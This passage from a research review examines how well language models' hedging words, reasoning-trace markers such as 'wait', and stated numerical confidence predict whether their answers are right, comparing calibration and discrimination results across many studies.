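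The fitted values are erratic. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the value for "not completely confident" was 0.003 on medical questions and 0.760 on science questions. For GPT-4o on science questions, the value for "I think" was 0.71 and the value for "likely" was exactly 0. These values come from a fitting procedure and aren't plain accuracies, but values this extreme probably come from phrases that were used only a few times. The lists also include words such as "because" and "important", which aren't epistemic markers.

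*Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024), by Peiqi Wang and colleagues, corrects the wording instead of the table. Their method learns which hedging phrases to replace, and with what. If "likely" answers are right too rarely, for instance, it could change "likely" to "maybe" in some of them. Readers then don't need a table, but the method still has to learn the replacements from answers marked right or wrong.

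### Grouping similar phrases

Grouping rare phrases reduces the noise in their measured accuracy. Suppose three phrases are used 20 times each, and the claims they hedge are right 70% of the time. The accuracy estimate for each phrase has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Pooling the 60 uses reduces the margin to about 12 points.

Duan and colleagues use a softer version of this idea. Their procedure gives each phrase $i$ a value $c_i$ that predicts right and wrong answers as well as possible, but adds a penalty

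$$\gamma \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,(c_i - c_j)^2$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the similarity of two phrases and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. A rare phrase is therefore pulled towards the values of similar phrases, while a common one can resist if the data are clear. The weakness is in how they measure similarity, which is by overlap in short sequences, apparently of three letters. By that measure "likely" closely resembles "unlikely" and has nothing in common with "probably".

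Broad groups of hedging phrases may also keep their order of accuracy better than single phrases. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) reports accuracy by type of wording for two models that answered questions from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts.

| Wording | Qwen3.5 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 79.9% | 70.9% |
| No hedge | 58.7% | 61.1% |
| "Believe", "likely" | 41.7% | 51.2% |
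| "Not sure", "possibly" | 28.3% | 30.0% |

The order is the same for both models, and the gaps are large. But the models didn't choose these hedges entirely by themselves. Pham and Tran's system first estimated how reliable each remembered fact was, then passed that estimate to the model as a hedge. The table shows that hedges can carry information about accuracy when a reliable source supplies it, but not that models choose hedges well unaided or that the order would hold on other kinds of questions.

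The coarsest comparison is between hedged and unhedged answers. Sadi and colleagues counted unprompted hedges and found that 64% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40% of unhedged ones.

However, grouping phrases does not control for question difficulty. In the invented example, merging "probably" and "perhaps" gives an accuracy of 75% on the easy questions and 43% on the hard ones.

### Controlling for difficulty

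If difficulty moves all the phrases together, one can measure it separately and correct for it. Bayes' rule splits the odds that an answer is right into two parts:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{right}\mid W)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid W)} = \log\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} + \log\frac{P(W\mid\text{right})}{P(W\mid\text{wrong})}$$

The first term on the right depends only on the model's overall accuracy on the question set. The second is the evidence from the phrase. Pham and Tran use the same kind of split to decide whether a model should rely on a document or its own memory. The split lets users set the first term for their own situation.

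In the invented example, the overall odds of a correct answer on the easy set are 4 to 1, and the odds for "perhaps" are half that, 2 to 1. On the hard set the overall odds are 1 to 1, so the predicted odds for "perhaps" are 1 to 2, or 33% accuracy, which matches the table. The correction needs only one new number, the model's overall accuracy on the new questions. Marking 100 random answers is enough to estimate it to within about 10 points.

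The example works perfectly because its counts give each phrase the same evidence term on both sets. The evidence terms of real phrases vary between sets. If they were stable, the phrases would rank in the same order on every question set, but the rank correlation is only 0.21. Correcting for difficulty should therefore remove much of the error across sets, but not all of it. Liu and colleagues did not try this correction, although their data would allow it.

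A cruder correction has worked across question sets. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, had three judge models score how confident each answer sounded. They then adjusted the average score $\mu$ with just two fitted numbers, $a$ and $b$:

$$\text{logit}(\mu') = a \cdot \text{logit}(\mu) + b, \qquad \text{logit}(\mu) = \log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

Another model rewrote the answers to match the adjusted scores. When Yeh and colleagues fitted the two numbers on one question set and applied them to another, calibration error still fell by an average of 12% to 47%, depending on the pair of sets. They note that this works when a model's miscalibration runs in the same direction on both sets. For example, if a model sounds too confident on both, toning down all its answers reduces the error on both, even if individual phrases don't keep the same meaning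 from one set to the other.

### Stronger and newer models

Liu and colleagues found that in more accurate models, each phrase's accuracy varied less between sets and the phrases kept their order better. Across the seven models, average accuracy had a correlation of -0.88 with the amount of variation and 0.75 with how well the order held. In the Qwen family, the variation fell from 31% of the mean for the smallest model to 19% for the largest.

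This is partly arithmetic, because if a model is right 95% of the time on every set, the accuracy of its phrases can't vary much, however carelessly it uses them. Arithmetic explains the better ordering less easily, but with only seven models, a correlation of 0.75 has a 95% interval from about zero to 0.96.

All seven models date from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on the leading models of 2026. Liu and Cohan come closest. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but measured internal confidence instead of accuracy. Duan and colleagues measured accuracy, but the newest model they tested, DeepSeek-V3.1, came out in 2025.

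A replication would need harder questions as well as newer models. If a model gets 98% of a question set right, a phrase used in 100 answers will appear in about two wrong ones, far too few to tell whether answers with "probably" are wrong more often than answers with "I'm confident".

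## Whether models hedge more when they are wrong

In most of the phrase-by-phrase studies, the researchers told the models to add a marker to each answer. Chatbot users rarely do that, so the hedges they see are mostly unprompted. Models hedge unprompted more often when they are wrong than when they are right, both in final answers and in the reasoning some models write first. But the difference is small, and part of it arises because models both hedge more and make more errors on hard questions.

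### Five models and 142 questions

Sadi and colleagues ran the most direct test on final answers. Before scoring any responses, they registered their hypotheses, including that a model "still sounds sure of itself" when it is wrong. They put 142 factual questions to Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B and Nemotron 3 Super. The questions came from existing sets on trivia, geography, medicine, law and common misconceptions.

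Each question had a complete version and an incomplete one that left out who or what it was about. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The answer key stayed the same, so a model that answered the incomplete version usually had to guess the subject.

Two of the researchers each scored about half of the study's 5,620 responses, some of which came from other tasks, and both scored a shared sample of 600. They marked each factual answer as right, wrong or an abstention, and coded its wording as hedged, qualified or assertive. Answers with "I think" or "might" counted as hedged, those with "definitely" counted as assertive, and plain statements counted as qualified.

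The reported percentages are enough to rebuild the counts for the 1,169 answers that the models attempted, to within an answer or so.

| | Wrong | Right | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 128 | 72 | 200 | 64.0% |
| Not hedged | 390 | 579 | 969 | 40.2% |
| Total | 518 | 651 | 1,169 | 44.3% |

### A clear association but a poor warning

Models hedged on 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, so the odds of an error were 2.6 times as high with a hedge as without one. If hedges and errors were unrelated and the answers were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance about once in a billion tries. The answers aren't independent, because up to ten of them share each question, but the association was still highly significant (p = 0.0002) when Sadi and colleagues allowed for differences between questions and models.

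Hedges do much worse as a warning. Checking the 200 hedged answers out of 1,169 finds 128 errors, compared with about 89 when checking 200 answers at random. But the other 390 errors, 75.3% of the total, are in answers without a hedge. A reader who discards every hedged answer and trusts the rest will be wrong 40.2% of the time, which is little better than the 44.3% from trusting every answer.

Both results come from the same table. A significance test checks whether the two hedging rates differ at all, and with over a thousand answers it can easily detect a modest difference. With ten times as many answers at the same hedging rates, the p-value would be far smaller, but three quarters of the errors would still come without a hedge. AUROC doesn't rise just because the sample is larger, and here it was only 0.56.

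The models also hedged too rarely for hedges to mark most of their errors. They hedged 17% of their answers, in line with the reluctance to hedge that Zhou and colleagues found. Even if all 200 hedges had been on wrong answers, they would have marked only 39% of the errors.

Words that express strong confidence, such as "definitely", appeared in 2.1% of wrong answers, and the reported AUROC implies that they were no more common in correct ones.

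The share of wrong answers that included a hedge ranged from 17.5% for Nemotron 3 Super to 39.2% for Gemma 4. Sadi and colleagues don't report how often each model hedged its right answers, so Gemma 4 may be better at marking its errors, or it may hedge more often whether it is right or wrong.

### When the question is incomplete

When the referent was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of the time, and the share of their answers that were wrong rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. Errors also rose in the 469 cases where the same model answered both versions of a question, so the rise doesn't come from a change in which questions were answered. In 97 of these cases the model was right only on the complete version, and in 20 it was right only on the incomplete version.

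The models guessed more on incomplete questions, but they did not hedge their wrong answers significantly more often. They hedged 27.3% of wrong answers on incomplete questions and 22.3% on complete ones (p = 0.27). With only about 250 wrong answers of each kind, the data are compatible with anything from a small drop in hedging to a rise of about 12 percentage points.

Splitting the earlier table by version shows where the extra errors went.

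| | Complete: wrong / all | Share wrong | Incomplete: wrong / all | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 61 / 96 | 64% | 67 / 104 | 64% |
| Not hedged | 212 / 602 | 35% | 178 / 367 | 49% |

Hedged answers were wrong equally often on complete and incomplete questions, but unhedged answers were wrong much more often on incomplete ones. A user who had learned from complete questions that about a third of unhedged answers are wrong would trust unhedged answers to incomplete questions too much.

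The overall hedging rate rose from 14% to 22%, but the largest increase was on right answers, where it doubled from 8.2% to 16.4%. Those extra hedges may be appropriate, since a right answer can be a lucky guess, although AUROC counts them as mistakes. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions stated an assumed referent or mentioned that something was missing, either of which would have helped a user more than "I think".

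### How far to trust the labels

The hedging codes are the weakest part of the study. In the first round, the two raters' agreement on wording had a Cohen's kappa of 0.498, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. They reread the definitions, rescored the wording once, and reached a kappa of 1.0 on 359 answers. Perfect agreement is surprising on a judgment they had just found so difficult, and even the trained newspaper readers agreed only 80% of the time. The raters may have settled on a nearly mechanical rule, such as looking for particular words, which would be consistent but have the same problems as a word list.

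The rubric also put answers with "likely" or "generally" in the same category as plain statements, so "It's likely Dodoma" counted as unhedged. The true share of wrong answers with any hedge is therefore probably higher than 24.7%.

The correctness labels also contained errors. Both raters had marked as wrong many replies that only asked for missing information, such as "I'm not sure which team you're referring to". The researchers reviewed 468 replies with help from an AI model and recoded 247 as abstentions.

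Excluding the 247 requests for clarification was the right decision, and it probably had a large effect on the hedging results, because such requests often contain phrases like "I'm not sure". If they had all stayed in the table as hedged wrong answers, hedges would have marked 49% of the errors, and the AUROC would have been about 0.69. These are upper limits, since the raters may not have coded every such reply as hedged. Still, two studies of the same model could reach quite different conclusions just because one counts a request for clarification as a wrong answer.

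Other choices may have weakened the link between hedging and error. The system prompt told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which probably discouraged openings like "I'm not sure, but". Fourteen of the questions referred to multiple-choice options that the models were not given, and those questions accounted for about 56 of the 273 wrong answers to complete questions. None of the five models is a leading commercial model.

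### Hedges in written reasoning

Reasoning traces, the text that some models write before they answer, can run to thousands of words, so they contain many more hedges than a one-line answer. Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025), in *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, studied traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two sets of questions. The models solved about 70% of the 4,428 mathematics problems in Omni-MATH, but only about 9% of the expert-level questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which covers many subjects.

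For each trace, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues calculated the share of sentences that contain a hedge from a fixed list. The median was about 10% on Omni-MATH and 20% on HLE. Traces with more hedging led to right answers less often, but the correlations were weak, and the correlation for Claude on HLE was not statistically significant.

The correlations are hard to compare between the two sets. When only 9% of answers are right, even a good signal can't correlate strongly with being right. AUROC doesn't have this problem. If hedging rates follow bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers, a correlation $r$ at accuracy $p$ can be converted with

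$$d = \frac{|r|}{\sqrt{p(1-p)(1-r^2)}}, \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations and $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value.

| Model and questions | Accuracy | Correlation | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, Omni-MATH | 72.5% | -0.24 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Omni-MATH | 69.1% | -0.14 | 0.59 |
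| DeepSeek-R1, HLE | 8.6% | -0.10 | 0.60 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, HLE | 9.2% | -0.04 | 0.54 |

These values are rough because hedging rates are unlikely to be normally distributed. They suggest that hedging in DeepSeek-R1's traces was about as informative on HLE as hedging in Claude's was on Omni-MATH, despite the lower correlation. The hedge list is also very broad. It includes "would", "should" and "mainly", which often don't express doubt and probably make the hedging rate less informative.

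### Words for doubt and words for hard problems

Some individual words were much more informative than the overall hedging rate. For each word, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues divided the model's accuracy on answers whose traces contain that word by its overall accuracy. These are some of the ratios on Omni-MATH.

| Word in the trace | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| "guess" | 0.42 | 0.80 |
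| "complexity" | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| "stuck" | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| "hard" | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| "likely" | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| "probably" | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| "position" | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| "on" | 0.93 | 0.94 |

DeepSeek-R1 was right about 30% of the time when it used the word "guess", compared with 72.5% overall. "Guess" and "probably" express doubt about an answer, whereas "hard" and "complexity" describe the problem. "Position" does neither, but its ratios are close to those of "probably".

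The likely reason is the subject matter. Problems about arranging things in positions tend to belong to discrete mathematics, where DeepSeek-R1 solved 58% and Claude 55%. A word that appeared only in discrete mathematics, and in a typical mix of those problems, would have a ratio of 0.80 for both models even if it expressed no doubt. Even "on" has a ratio below 1. Almost any word is more likely to appear in a long trace than in a short one, and on Omni-MATH the long traces ended in wrong answers more often.

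"Probably" is therefore hardly more informative than the kind of problem. "Guess" is more informative, at least for DeepSeek-R1. The model solved at least 58% of the problems in every branch of mathematics and every tier of difficulty, so neither branch nor difficulty can explain why its accuracy is only 30% when it writes "guess", although the length of the traces may explain some of the drop. The model may tend to write "guess" when it has failed to derive an answer, in which case the word would be a sign of a failed attempt and not just of a hard problem.

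Vanhoyweghen and colleagues acknowledge that their markers may simply be more common on difficult problems. Such markers would still help a reader choose which answers to check, since models are more likely to get hard problems wrong. They would be much less useful to a reader who already knows that the problems are hard.

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues also tested a simple rule that predicts a wrong answer if the trace contains any of the five most predictive words, apparently "complexity", "guess", "stuck", "hard" and "involved". On Omni-MATH, the rule flagged 61% of wrong answers and 31% of right ones, for an AUROC of 0.65. On HLE, it flagged 66% and 44%, for an AUROC of 0.61, but that test had only 140 answers. The researchers appear to have chosen the words using all the answers, including the test answers, so both AUROCs are probably somewhat too high. The rule easily beat the models'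 stated confidence, but the comparison was unfair because the researchers turned each stated percentage into a prediction by flipping a coin weighted by it, which discards most of the information in the percentage.

Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, studied short explanations instead of full reasoning traces. They had four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, label what teachers were doing in mathematics lessons, such as restating a student's words, and briefly justify each label. Among 30,300 labels, the justifications for wrong ones had a higher density of tentative words such as "might" and "could" (p < 0.001). The text gives no densities to support the abstract's claim that faulty reasoning was "five times more likely" to rely on such words.

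One of their examples shows why this is hard to interpret. In justifying a wrong label, the model wrote that the teacher was clarifying a student's idea that a measurement "might not be the whole volume". Ahtisham and colleagues read this "might" as a sign of the model's uncertainty, but the doubt is about the student's measurement, not the label. Conversations about uncertain ideas may be harder to label, in which case "might" would predict errors even if the model never expressed doubt about its labels. A classifier that used every word in the justifications was right 81% of the time, but it relied partly on vocabulary specific to the task, such as "verbatim", which suggested that the label "restating" was correct, and "rephrase", which suggested that it was wrong.

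### The many uses of "wait"

Reasoning traces often contain the word "wait", as in "Wait, that can't be right". Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, measured the probability that models assigned to various words at the start of each new paragraph. For a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the average probability of "Wait" was 25.8% in traces that ended in wrong answers and 15.4% in traces that ended in right ones.

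The words most associated with errors differ between models, so a word list made for one model may fail on another. For QwQ-32B, which seems to share the same base model, "Alternatively" was among these words (17.8% and 7.8%), but "Wait" was not. The words were nearly the same for three sizes of DeepSeek-R1, which suggests that they depend more on training data than on model size.

"Wait" doesn't always express doubt. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that "wait" and "but" were among the most frequent markers both before and after the point in each trace where the model settles on its answer. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) followed a version of the OLMo-3 model through training on a problem that it solved at all three stages examined. The number of "wait"s rose from 10 to 16 to 36, while the length of the trace grew much less. At the last stage, the model wrote "Wait, 2 is 2/1."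 This is only one problem, but the count rose while the answers stayed correct, so some of these "wait"s are probably habit.

The word "wait" may also help models get answers right. When Hwang and colleagues blocked models from using the words associated with errors, average accuracy fell from 81.0% to 77.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 74.7% to 70.1% for QwQ, though it rose slightly for a third model trained on only about 1,000 examples. If "wait" often begins a successful correction, rejecting every trace that contains it would discard many correct answers. *SELFDOUBT* addresses this by using the ratio of hedging to explicit self-checking, so doubts count for less if the model then checks them.

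### Hedges and the length of the trace

Longer traces contain more of most words, including hedges. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, counted words such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" in the output of Qwen3-8B on 500 mathematics problems. The count had an AUROC of 0.81, much higher than any of the hedging results above. Althoubi then removed the effect of length by subtracting the number of hedges expected for an output of that length, and the AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

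Suppose a typical trace has 10 hedges per 1,000 words. An 8,000-word trace with 80 hedges and a 1,000-word trace with 10 both have the expected number, but the raw counts would suggest eight times as much uncertainty in the longer one.

Dividing the hedge count by length gave an AUROC of 0.61, which is weak but better than chance, so Althoubi goes a little too far in calling hedge counts length "wearing a semantic costume". Subtracting the effect of length may also remove some of the signal, because a model that is unsure may both hedge more and write more. The 0.61 is consistent with the rough values of 0.54 to 0.65 for Vanhoyweghen and colleagues' hedging rate, which is a share of sentences and so already allows for length. With length accounted for, hedging in reasoning seems to separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.6.

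The length of a reasoning trace is often a better signal by itself. In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) found that length's average AUROC over ten sets of questions was within two or three points of the average for the models' stated confidence. They link this to "forking tokens", words at which the model could easily have continued in several ways. These often include "maybe" and "wait".

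How well length separates right answers from wrong ones depends heavily on the questions. Althoubi found AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.97 on open-ended mathematics but only 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice questions. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues found no signal from length on HLE, although Devic and colleagues object that a test with so few right answers is a poor guide. In *U-Space* (2026), the median wrong trace was 1.3 to 4.8 times as long as the median right one, depending on the benchmark, but the two groups overlapped so much that length was little help in judging any single answer.

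Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, looked for signs of error in how uncertain five small models were about each next token (a word or part of one), rather than in the text itself. On school mathematics, the pattern of uncertainty over the whole reasoning trace predicted errors with an AUROC of up to 0.81, and the first 300 tokens were enough to reach 0.80. On logic puzzles, the results for two of the models were close to chance. The method also needs access to a model's internal calculations, which users of commercial chatbots generally don't have.

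### Final answers or reasoning

Hedges seem slightly more informative in reasoning than in final answers, with AUROCs of roughly 0.54 to 0.65 in reasoning and 0.56 in final answers. But the reasoning results come mostly from mathematics and very hard exam questions, while the final-answer result comes from short factual questions put to different models. A direct test would score hedges in both the reasoning and the final answer of the same responses, which none of these studies did.

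Reasoning may also be a shrinking source of evidence. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. If a model writes nothing before its answer, hedges can be counted only in the answer itself.

### Right and wrong answers to the same question

Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question can show whether hedges carry information beyond the question's difficulty. Sadi and colleagues approximate this comparison for final answers with a statistical model that gives each question its own baseline rate of hedging. The odds of a hedge were 2.45 times as high on wrong answers as on right ones (95% interval 1.53 to 3.93). The unadjusted ratio is 2.64, so most of the association remains after the adjustment. The adjustment is only partial because the model's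 estimate still draws on some of the differences between questions.

The best evidence on reasoning traces comes from *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026), which compared several models on the same visual puzzles. With the puzzle, the model and the length of the trace held fixed, wrong traces contained 0.43 more hedge markers per 1,000 characters than correct ones (p = 0.0007). This suggests that hedges in reasoning don't only reflect difficulty or length. On a second task, on relational reasoning, wrong traces were more repetitive but did not contain significantly more hedges. Each model made only five to eight errors on that task, so the comparison could easily have missed a difference.

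Wang's list of markers includes "wait", "actually" and "hmm", so the result may partly reflect habit rather than uncertainty. Each model also attempted each puzzle only once, so the study compares models that solved a puzzle with models that failed it. It doesn't show whether one model hedges more on its own failed attempts.

The evidence for response length is cleaner. *ShorterBetter* (2025) describes an experiment in which two small models answered 150 mathematics problems ten times each. On problems that a model got right on some attempts and wrong on others, its wrong responses averaged 5,541 more tokens than its right ones for one model and 5,910 more for the other. Difficulty can't explain the gap, because each comparison was between responses from the same model to the same problem.

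The same experiment would work for hedges, and much of the data already exists. Althoubi collected eight answers per problem from each model and released each answer's grade, length and hedge count, so anyone with an ordinary computer could check whether a model hedges more on the attempts it gets wrong.

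## Hedges compared with numerical confidence

A user can ask a model for a number instead of interpreting its hedges. For example, Terranova and colleagues told models to answer a multiple-choice question and give "your confidence as a percentage". A number needs no mapper, and people disagree much less about what 70% means than about what "probably" means. But stated numbers also have serious faults, and hedges are better calibrated in several comparisons.

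### Scoring a stated number

Researchers can calculate ECE and AUROC directly from stated numbers. Many also report the Brier score, the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(q_i - z_i)^2$$

Here $q_i$ is the stated confidence and $z_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. A wrong answer stated with 90% confidence adds 0.81 to the sum, and one stated with 60% confidence adds 0.36.

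The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination. The ten invented answers from the first section, with confidences of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.40, have a Brier score of 0.219. Giving all ten a confidence of 0.60 lowers the ECE from 0.09 to zero but raises the Brier score to 0.24, because the confidences no longer separate right answers from wrong ones. In general, giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's accuracy $p$ produces a Brier score of $p(1-p)$. A lower score is possible only if the confidences carry some information about which answers are right.

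If a model states confidence $q$ in an answer that has probability $p$ of being right, its expected Brier score is $p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$, which is smallest at $q = p$. The model therefore can't improve its expected score by exaggerating or understating its confidence, which makes the Brier score useful as a training reward.

### Three early results

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to state its confidence, using its measured accuracy as the target. Later work confirms that such training helps on questions like those the model was trained on, but less on other kinds.

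Katherine Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that models tuned on human feedback stated confidence that was better calibrated than their token probabilities, the probabilities they assign to the words of the answer. Tao and colleagues found that this depends on the model. Across three sets of factual questions, stated numbers always had the lower calibration error for gpt-oss-120b, while token probabilities always did for Qwen3-235B. Terranova and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, made token probabilities less well calibrated and stated numbers better calibrated. That fits Tian's explanation, but token probabilities were still better calibrated than stated numbers in their multiple-choice tests.

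*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Miao Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reported that models stated too much confidence and mostly used a few high round numbers. Newer models still do this.

### How stated numbers fail, and whether hedges fail too

Overconfidence is worst on hard questions. On SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts, Tao and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.81 for the confidence numbers Llama 4 Scout stated. For an overconfident model, an ECE that large means an average confidence above 80% and fewer than one right answer in five. When they just asked the questions and scored the wording of the answers, the same model's ECE was still 0.72, presumably because it seldom hedged and plain statements sound confident.

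Models also use a few confidence values most of the time. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. The three most common values made up 78% to 92% of each model's replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 100 in 68% of cases and was right in 79% of those. GPT-5.2 answered 95 most often and was right in 85% of those cases.

Some of Dai and Wang's figures are hard to reconcile. Gemini was right on 78% of all questions, so a confidence of "100" carried almost no information about whether the answer was correct. Given these figures, AUROC could be at most about 0.57 even if the model ranked all its other answers perfectly, yet they report 0.79. They average over three question sets, which may explain part of the gap, but their discrimination results need confirmation.

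Expected calibration error (ECE) is also less reliable when a model favours certain confidence values. If a third of its answers have a stated confidence of exactly 90, a small change in the boundary between two groups can move a third of the data from one to the other. Answers cluster even more when grouped by unprompted hedges, because most contain none.

The third weakness is that the replies depend on how the request is worded. When Dai and Wang asked for a number between 60 and 100, models' replies crowded closer to the top instead of spreading over the new range. When they asked for a number between 3 and 38, 18% of Gemini's replies and 21% of those from a small Qwen model fell clearly outside the range. Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20, which gave slightly better discrimination than 0 to 100 for every model they tested, though the doubts about their discrimination figures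 apply here too. An older paper, *Reliable Decision Making via Calibration Oriented Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), also favored coarser scales after finding that words and a scale from 0 to 10 were both better calibrated than a scale from 0 to 100 on Llama-3-8B.

Hedges have no numerical range to misread, but they depend on the prompt at least as much as numerical confidence does, since models hedge far more often when told to.

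Finally, confidence training transfers poorly. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1-mini to give numerical confidence that matched its accuracy on general knowledge, mathematics and trivia questions. ECE fell from 0.4–0.75 to under 0.1 on new questions from the same three sets, but results were mixed on sets not used in training.

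| Question set | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Law | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

Discrimination improved a little on all three question sets, but calibration got worse on common misconceptions. Similarly, the accuracy of answers with a given hedge on one question set is a poor predictor of their accuracy on another.

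### Four signals on multiple-choice questions

Terranova and colleagues compared four confidence signals in 23 versions of openly available models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on the same 1,000 questions in each of seven languages. The signals were the token probability of the chosen letter, the share of ten repeated answers that agreed, a hedge, and a stated percentage. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by repeated sampling and hedges, with stated percentages last.

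The prompt in this test asked for a letter and then, on a separate line marked "Confidence", a hedge phrase. The model was in effect filling in a verbal rating scale, rather than hedging as it would in an ordinary answer. Asking for the hedge may also have changed the confidence it was supposed to reveal. The average ECE of the token probabilities was 0.11 when the prompt asked only for a letter, and 0.28 when it also asked for a hedge and gave examples.

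Calibration was better in English than in every other language, although the difference from French was not statistically significant. Accuracy explains part of the difference, since models that get more answers right tend to have lower calibration errors. But a gap remained after Terranova and colleagues adjusted for accuracy, and it was especially clear for hedges without examples in the prompt. Models may hedge less well in other languages, or the mapper may be less accurate for those hedges because it relied on only 80 rated expressions per language.

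The order changed when five models answered 500 questions per language in their own words instead of choosing from answer options. Hedges then had an ECE of 0.490, compared with 0.537 for token probabilities. A likely reason is that a single letter's probability is the probability of the answer itself, whereas the average token probability over a sentence also reflects how predictable the wording is. Both signals were still poor. The models were right about a quarter of the time, so assigning every answer 25% confidence would have brought the ECE close to zero. The AUROCs were 0.56 for hedges and 0.55 for token probabilities.

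### What an instruction to hedge changes

Tao and colleagues tested larger models, again with free answers. They scored hedges under two prompts. Under the plain prompt, models were to give a full answer in at most one sentence. The other prompt added an instruction to convey any uncertainty "by precisely hedging this answer". They also collected the models' stated numerical confidence and semantic uncertainty, which estimates confidence from how well repeated answers agree in meaning. These are averages on SimpleQA for the eight models with results for all four measures.

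| Signal | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges, plain prompt | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Hedges, with the instruction | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Stated numbers | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Repeated sampling | 0.37 | 0.73 |

Under the plain prompt, hedges barely separated right from wrong answers. When a one-sentence instruction to hedge was added, they separated them as well as stated numbers did and were much better calibrated. Tao and colleagues conclude that models are aware of their uncertainty but need an explicit prompt to express it. These results are averages, however, and the gain varied widely between models. The instruction raised the AUROC of Claude Sonnet 4's hedges from 0.62 to 0.82, but that of GPT-5's only from 0.50 to 0.53. GPT-5's stated numbers reached 0.72 on the same questions, so it had a usable signal that its hedges did not convey even with the instruction.

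When Tao and colleagues let GPT-5 write about 1,000 tokens of reasoning before it answered, both its stated numbers and its hedges improved.

### Why the rankings differ

Whether hedges outperform numerical confidence can depend on whether the test measures calibration or discrimination. Tao and colleagues report 16 comparisons between instructed hedges and stated numbers, including those on the two other question sets. Hedges were better calibrated in 13 of them, but numbers discriminated better in 10. In all six comparisons with token probabilities, hedges had the lower calibration error, but token probabilities had the higher AUROC.

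Hedges probably have lower ECE partly because they translate into lower numbers. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time. If it always states 95%, its ECE is 0.55. If it always writes "probably" and the mapper converts that to 65%, its ECE is 0.25. The second model looks much better calibrated, although neither model's confidence helps a reader decide which answers to check, because it never varies. On hard question sets such as SimpleQA, any signal with moderate values will have a lower ECE than one that stays near the top of the scale.

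Someone with an answer key can correct a signal's scale, so the signal with the better AUROC is more useful to them. The calibration result matters more to a reader without an answer key, who has to take each signal at face value.

The mapper from words to probabilities also affects calibration. For the model that always writes "probably", reading the word as 60% gives an ECE of 0.20 and reading it as 75% gives 0.35. Both readings are common. Liu, Zong and colleagues assigned probabilities to hedges from measured accuracies instead of human readings, which favored the hedges.

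Refusals can have a larger effect than any of this. Tao and colleagues exclude them from the ECE but include them in the AUROC with a confidence of zero. Suppose a model declines 50 of 100 questions, answers 25 correctly and 25 incorrectly, and never hedges. If refusals count as failures, two thirds of the failures have zero confidence, and the AUROC is 0.83. Some of the gain from the hedging instruction may therefore come from models declining more often, which helps users, rather than from hedging.

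Some studies score hedges and numerical confidence on different scales. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) uses ECE for numbers and Yule's Y for words. Yule's Y measures the association between two yes-or-no variables and runs from -1 to 1, with 0 for no association. For the hedges and errors that Sadi and colleagues counted, it is about 0.24, but we can't tell whether that is better or worse than an ECE of, for example, 0.15.

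Words may also have a real advantage over numbers because numerical expressions of confidence are rare in training data. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) inserted expressions of confidence into factual statements and measured the effect on the calibration of the models' own probabilities. "Possibly" improved calibration more consistently than phrases like "I'm 0% confident".

### Rewarding honest numbers

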